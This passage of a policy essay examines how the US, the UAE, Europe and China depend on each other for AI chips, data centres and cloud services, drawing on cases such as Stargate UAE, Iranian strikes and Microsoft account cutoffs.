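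The licences that followed were much smaller. In November 2025 the American government let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 35,000 would use 70 megawatts, about a third of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. The remaining chips would need further licences, including those of American companies. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the Commerce Department to publish the requirements. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell what would cause G42 to lose its supply.

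In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centres in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. "We are not hedging," the Emirati ambassador in Washington said in May 2026 (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In the Shapley example's terms, the UAE gave up much of its outside option before it had received most of the chips. Its investments in the United States may give it some influence there, but the American government could seize or freeze them too.

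The UAE contributes land, money and, above all, electricity. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, 2026) calculates that, at full load, the campus's first gigawatt would use nearly three times as much power as all the country's data centres did in 2025, and the full campus would use a quarter as much as the whole country. State-backed companies are building a solar and battery project to supply 1 gigawatt day and night from 2027, and a gas plant of the same size for data centres. In the United States, a new AI campus can wait years for a grid connection. The Emirati state plans the power stations, the lines and much of the demand together, so it can offer American companies a complementary input that is scarce at home.

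The UAE gets computing capacity on its own soil, chips for its national champion, and income from the site. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the first phase could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The ambassador said the campus could serve about half the world's population. That is plausible if people only ask occasional questions. Four billion people using AI as lightly as the casual Chinese users ChinaTalk describes would need only about 13,000 H100-equivalents, though AI agents would need far more.

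The UAE cannot replace the chips or the leading American models by itself. If the United States stopped supplying it, G42 could keep running the installed chips for a time and use open-weight models, including Chinese ones. It could also look for chips in China, but Huawei cannot make enough even for Chinese customers. The United States would lose a site with plentiful power that would take years to replace at home. Each side can hurt the other, but the UAE would fall behind faster.

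By August 2026 contractors had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The first chips had arrived by May. In late October the first 200 megawatts were still due to start before the end of the year, and everything after the first gigawatt was still only planned.

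### Within range of Iran

Iran has no share in these data centres and no say over their chips, but it has already put some of them out of action. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April the Iranian armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the region's data centres again.

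Six people told Reuters that the UAE was rethinking the campus. The first phase would go ahead with more protection, but the other 4 gigawatts would probably go to sites around the country, some of them underground. Officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, and designers were adding missile interceptors and electronic jamming. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Khazna, the company building the data centres, said all its existing ones had kept running through the fighting. Both companies have an interest in reassuring customers, but even in Reuters' account the UAE has not given up the project.

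The attacks weaken one American argument for building data centres in the Gulf. The Middle East Institute wants the United States to add computing capacity through foreign partners to "outscale China". Capacity that Iran can hit is less useful in a crisis, and the American government may have to choose between defending private data centres and losing them. American companies could reduce the risk by using Gulf data centres mainly to serve users. They can spread that work over many sites and move it if one fails, whereas large training runs work best with all the chips close together.

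### Accounts that stopped working

An operator can cut off service much more quietly than a missile can, and Microsoft did so twice in 2025. Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49 percent of it. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July. A few days later, Nayara's employees lost access to their Microsoft email and to Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging program. India does not recognise the European sanctions, and Nayara had paid for its licences. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the service within two days. By then Nayara had moved its email to an Indian provider.

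European officials had no authority in India, but they had cut off an Indian company's services through its American supplier, Microsoft. But Microsoft also had a business in India to protect, which was within the jurisdiction of an Indian court, and the cutoff lasted about a week.

The second customer was Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that it was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft investigated, and in September it disabled cloud storage and AI services that the unit was using. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first report. Microsoft could not prevent their storage by refusing to host them, because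 another company could store them just as well.

The third case is disputed. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and had switched to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, and that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection". Both accounts can be true if the court and Microsoft agreed to remove one user, but neither has published enough to show who made the decision. That autumn the court said it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German package.

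In each case the operator could act quickly and precisely, but its power did not last, because email and storage are easy to buy from someone else. A company that has built its products around one provider's databases and AI services would need much longer to move. Operators may also have to hand over customers' data. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China both have laws requiring their companies to answer government requests for data wherever it is stored. This is Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, and a customer may never learn that its data was handed over.

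### Renting chips that China cannot buy

American officials have the opposite problem when a Chinese company rents chips in a third country. In March 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives that held data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there and planned to take the finished model back to China. In November the newspaper reported that a Shanghai company had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia that it could not legally have imported into China.

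Export law was slow to cover remote rentals because it developed around things that cross borders, and a company that rents chips in Malaysia imports none of them. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned cloud providers that they could need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover most commercial training. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote use of a chip as it controls exports. The chip rule of 19 November 2026 already limits such rentals, but in its first weeks nobody could tell how well foreign operators would comply.

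The United States keeps more power over a rented chip than a sold one, because the operator can close the account. This power is greatest over a Chinese company that serves its users from rented chips abroad, because it would lose the service the same day. A company that rents chips for training needs them only until it has copied the weights. If the American government cuts off access after that, it can stop the company's next model but not the one already trained. Strict rental limits also hurt the United States, since they give Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei and they take business from operators in countries it wants as partners.

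### Hungary's battery plants

Malaysia and the UAE hope that foreign data centres will bring them skills and income. Hungary had similar hopes for electric-car battery plants, and *Hosting is not capturing* (Bartha, 2026) examines what the country gained. The Chinese company CATL announced a €7.3 billion plant in Debrecen in 2022, with about €800 million of Hungarian support. South Korean companies were already making batteries elsewhere in the country.

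Bartha compared the accounts of 28 battery firms with those of Hungary's largest companies from 2010 to 2024. The battery firms' revenue, after inflation, grew 119-fold between 2016 and 2024, and their workforce grew from 983 in 2018 to 12,058. To see how much of the revenue stayed with the firms, Bartha calculated value added, the sum of wages, depreciation and operating profit. Value added was 7.5 percent of revenue in the median battery firm, compared with 17.9 percent in the established, mostly foreign-owned export industries.

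Much of that gap reflects age. New plants run at a loss while they fill up, and export firms founded since 2015 reached only 10.6 percent, which differs from the battery firms' figure by an amount that could easily be chance. The battery firms reached 15 to 18 percent in their third year of sales and stayed there. The stronger evidence comes from the kind of work the firms do. Making battery cells brought in 88 percent of the group's revenue, but the median cell maker's value added was under 5 percent. Component makers kept about 17 percent but had only 7 percent of the revenue, and their share was not growing.

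The Hungarian government made its support conditional on investment, revenue and jobs. It could take research and skills into account but did not require them. Bartha concludes that the country swapped car assembly for battery assembly and stayed in the same dependent position.

The evidence covers few firms, and two of them supply about four-fifths of the revenue. CATL had not sold anything by the end of 2024. Value added is also low in any factory that buys expensive materials, however skilled its workers are. Bartha does not claim to show what different terms would have achieved. But the findings show that a country can attract a huge industry without getting its more valuable parts.

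A data centre is likely to give its host even fewer jobs, because it needs few people once it is running. The UAE has better terms than Hungary in one way, since G42 owns part of the business and is to receive its own chips. It also has an AI university, which opened before the campus. Whether the campus builds Emirati skill will depend on who administers the clusters and who develops models on them. OpenAI and Oracle will do much of the administration.

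### What a European cloud would still import

American companies provide about 75 percent of the world's cloud services, according to The Republic of Agora (2025), a site that reposts policy papers. After the Microsoft cases, European governments became more interested in "sovereign" clouds that a foreign government could not switch off. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets out four tiers, with stricter requirements on European ownership and location for more sensitive work (Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*).

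American companies have offered their own versions. Amazon, for example, is spending €7.8 billion on a separate European cloud. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that such products give customers more control over data and computing but often shift their dependence rather than remove it. Sukumar (2025), in *Tech's 'Sovereignty Washing' in Europe Will Ripple in the Global South*, is sceptical of the companies' promises. A European subsidiary with European staff would make it harder to carry out an American order quietly, but the American parent would still own the subsidiary and supply its software.

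A European operator removes that problem. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded €180 million of cloud contracts to four groups of providers, including OVHcloud and Scaleway of France and STACKIT of Germany, according to shanakaanslemperera's newsletter *The Sovereign AI Stack*. The money pays for services, but the same sum would build about 7 megawatts at Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt.

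European providers that specialise in renting out AI chips have trouble finding enough customers of their own. The chips lose value so quickly that they must be in use almost constantly to pay for themselves, and hospitals and defence ministries do not need that much computing. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, finds that many of the largest providers therefore sell spare capacity to the American cloud companies they mean to compete with. They also rely on Nvidia for both chips and finance.

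Replacing a cloud operator is easier than replacing the chips it uses. Akimitsu divides 10,000 by each market's concentration index to get an equivalent number of equal-sized firms. The result is about seven for cloud services, 1.2 for advanced chip packaging and one for the most advanced lithography. Europe has the lithography company, ASML, but would still import nearly all its AI chips. A European cloud could keep running its existing chips during an American embargo, but it would fall behind as others installed new ones.

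Europe also imports AI models. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, points out that no European ownership rule would have preserved access to Anthropic's two models in June 2026. But a hospital running an open-weight model, or one from the French company Mistral, on a European cloud would have been unaffected. Its model would have been weaker, though the difference may not matter for routine work.

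Tanner and colleagues, writing for Brookings (2026), recommend "managed interdependence" rather than full independence. Governments would identify where they depend on others at each layer, spread their purchases, and require technical standards that let them move work between providers. Europe could do this for email and storage within a few years, which would remove most of an operator's power to deny service. Advanced chips have too few suppliers for Europe to spread its purchases, so its best protection there is probably that American chipmakers cannot do without ASML.
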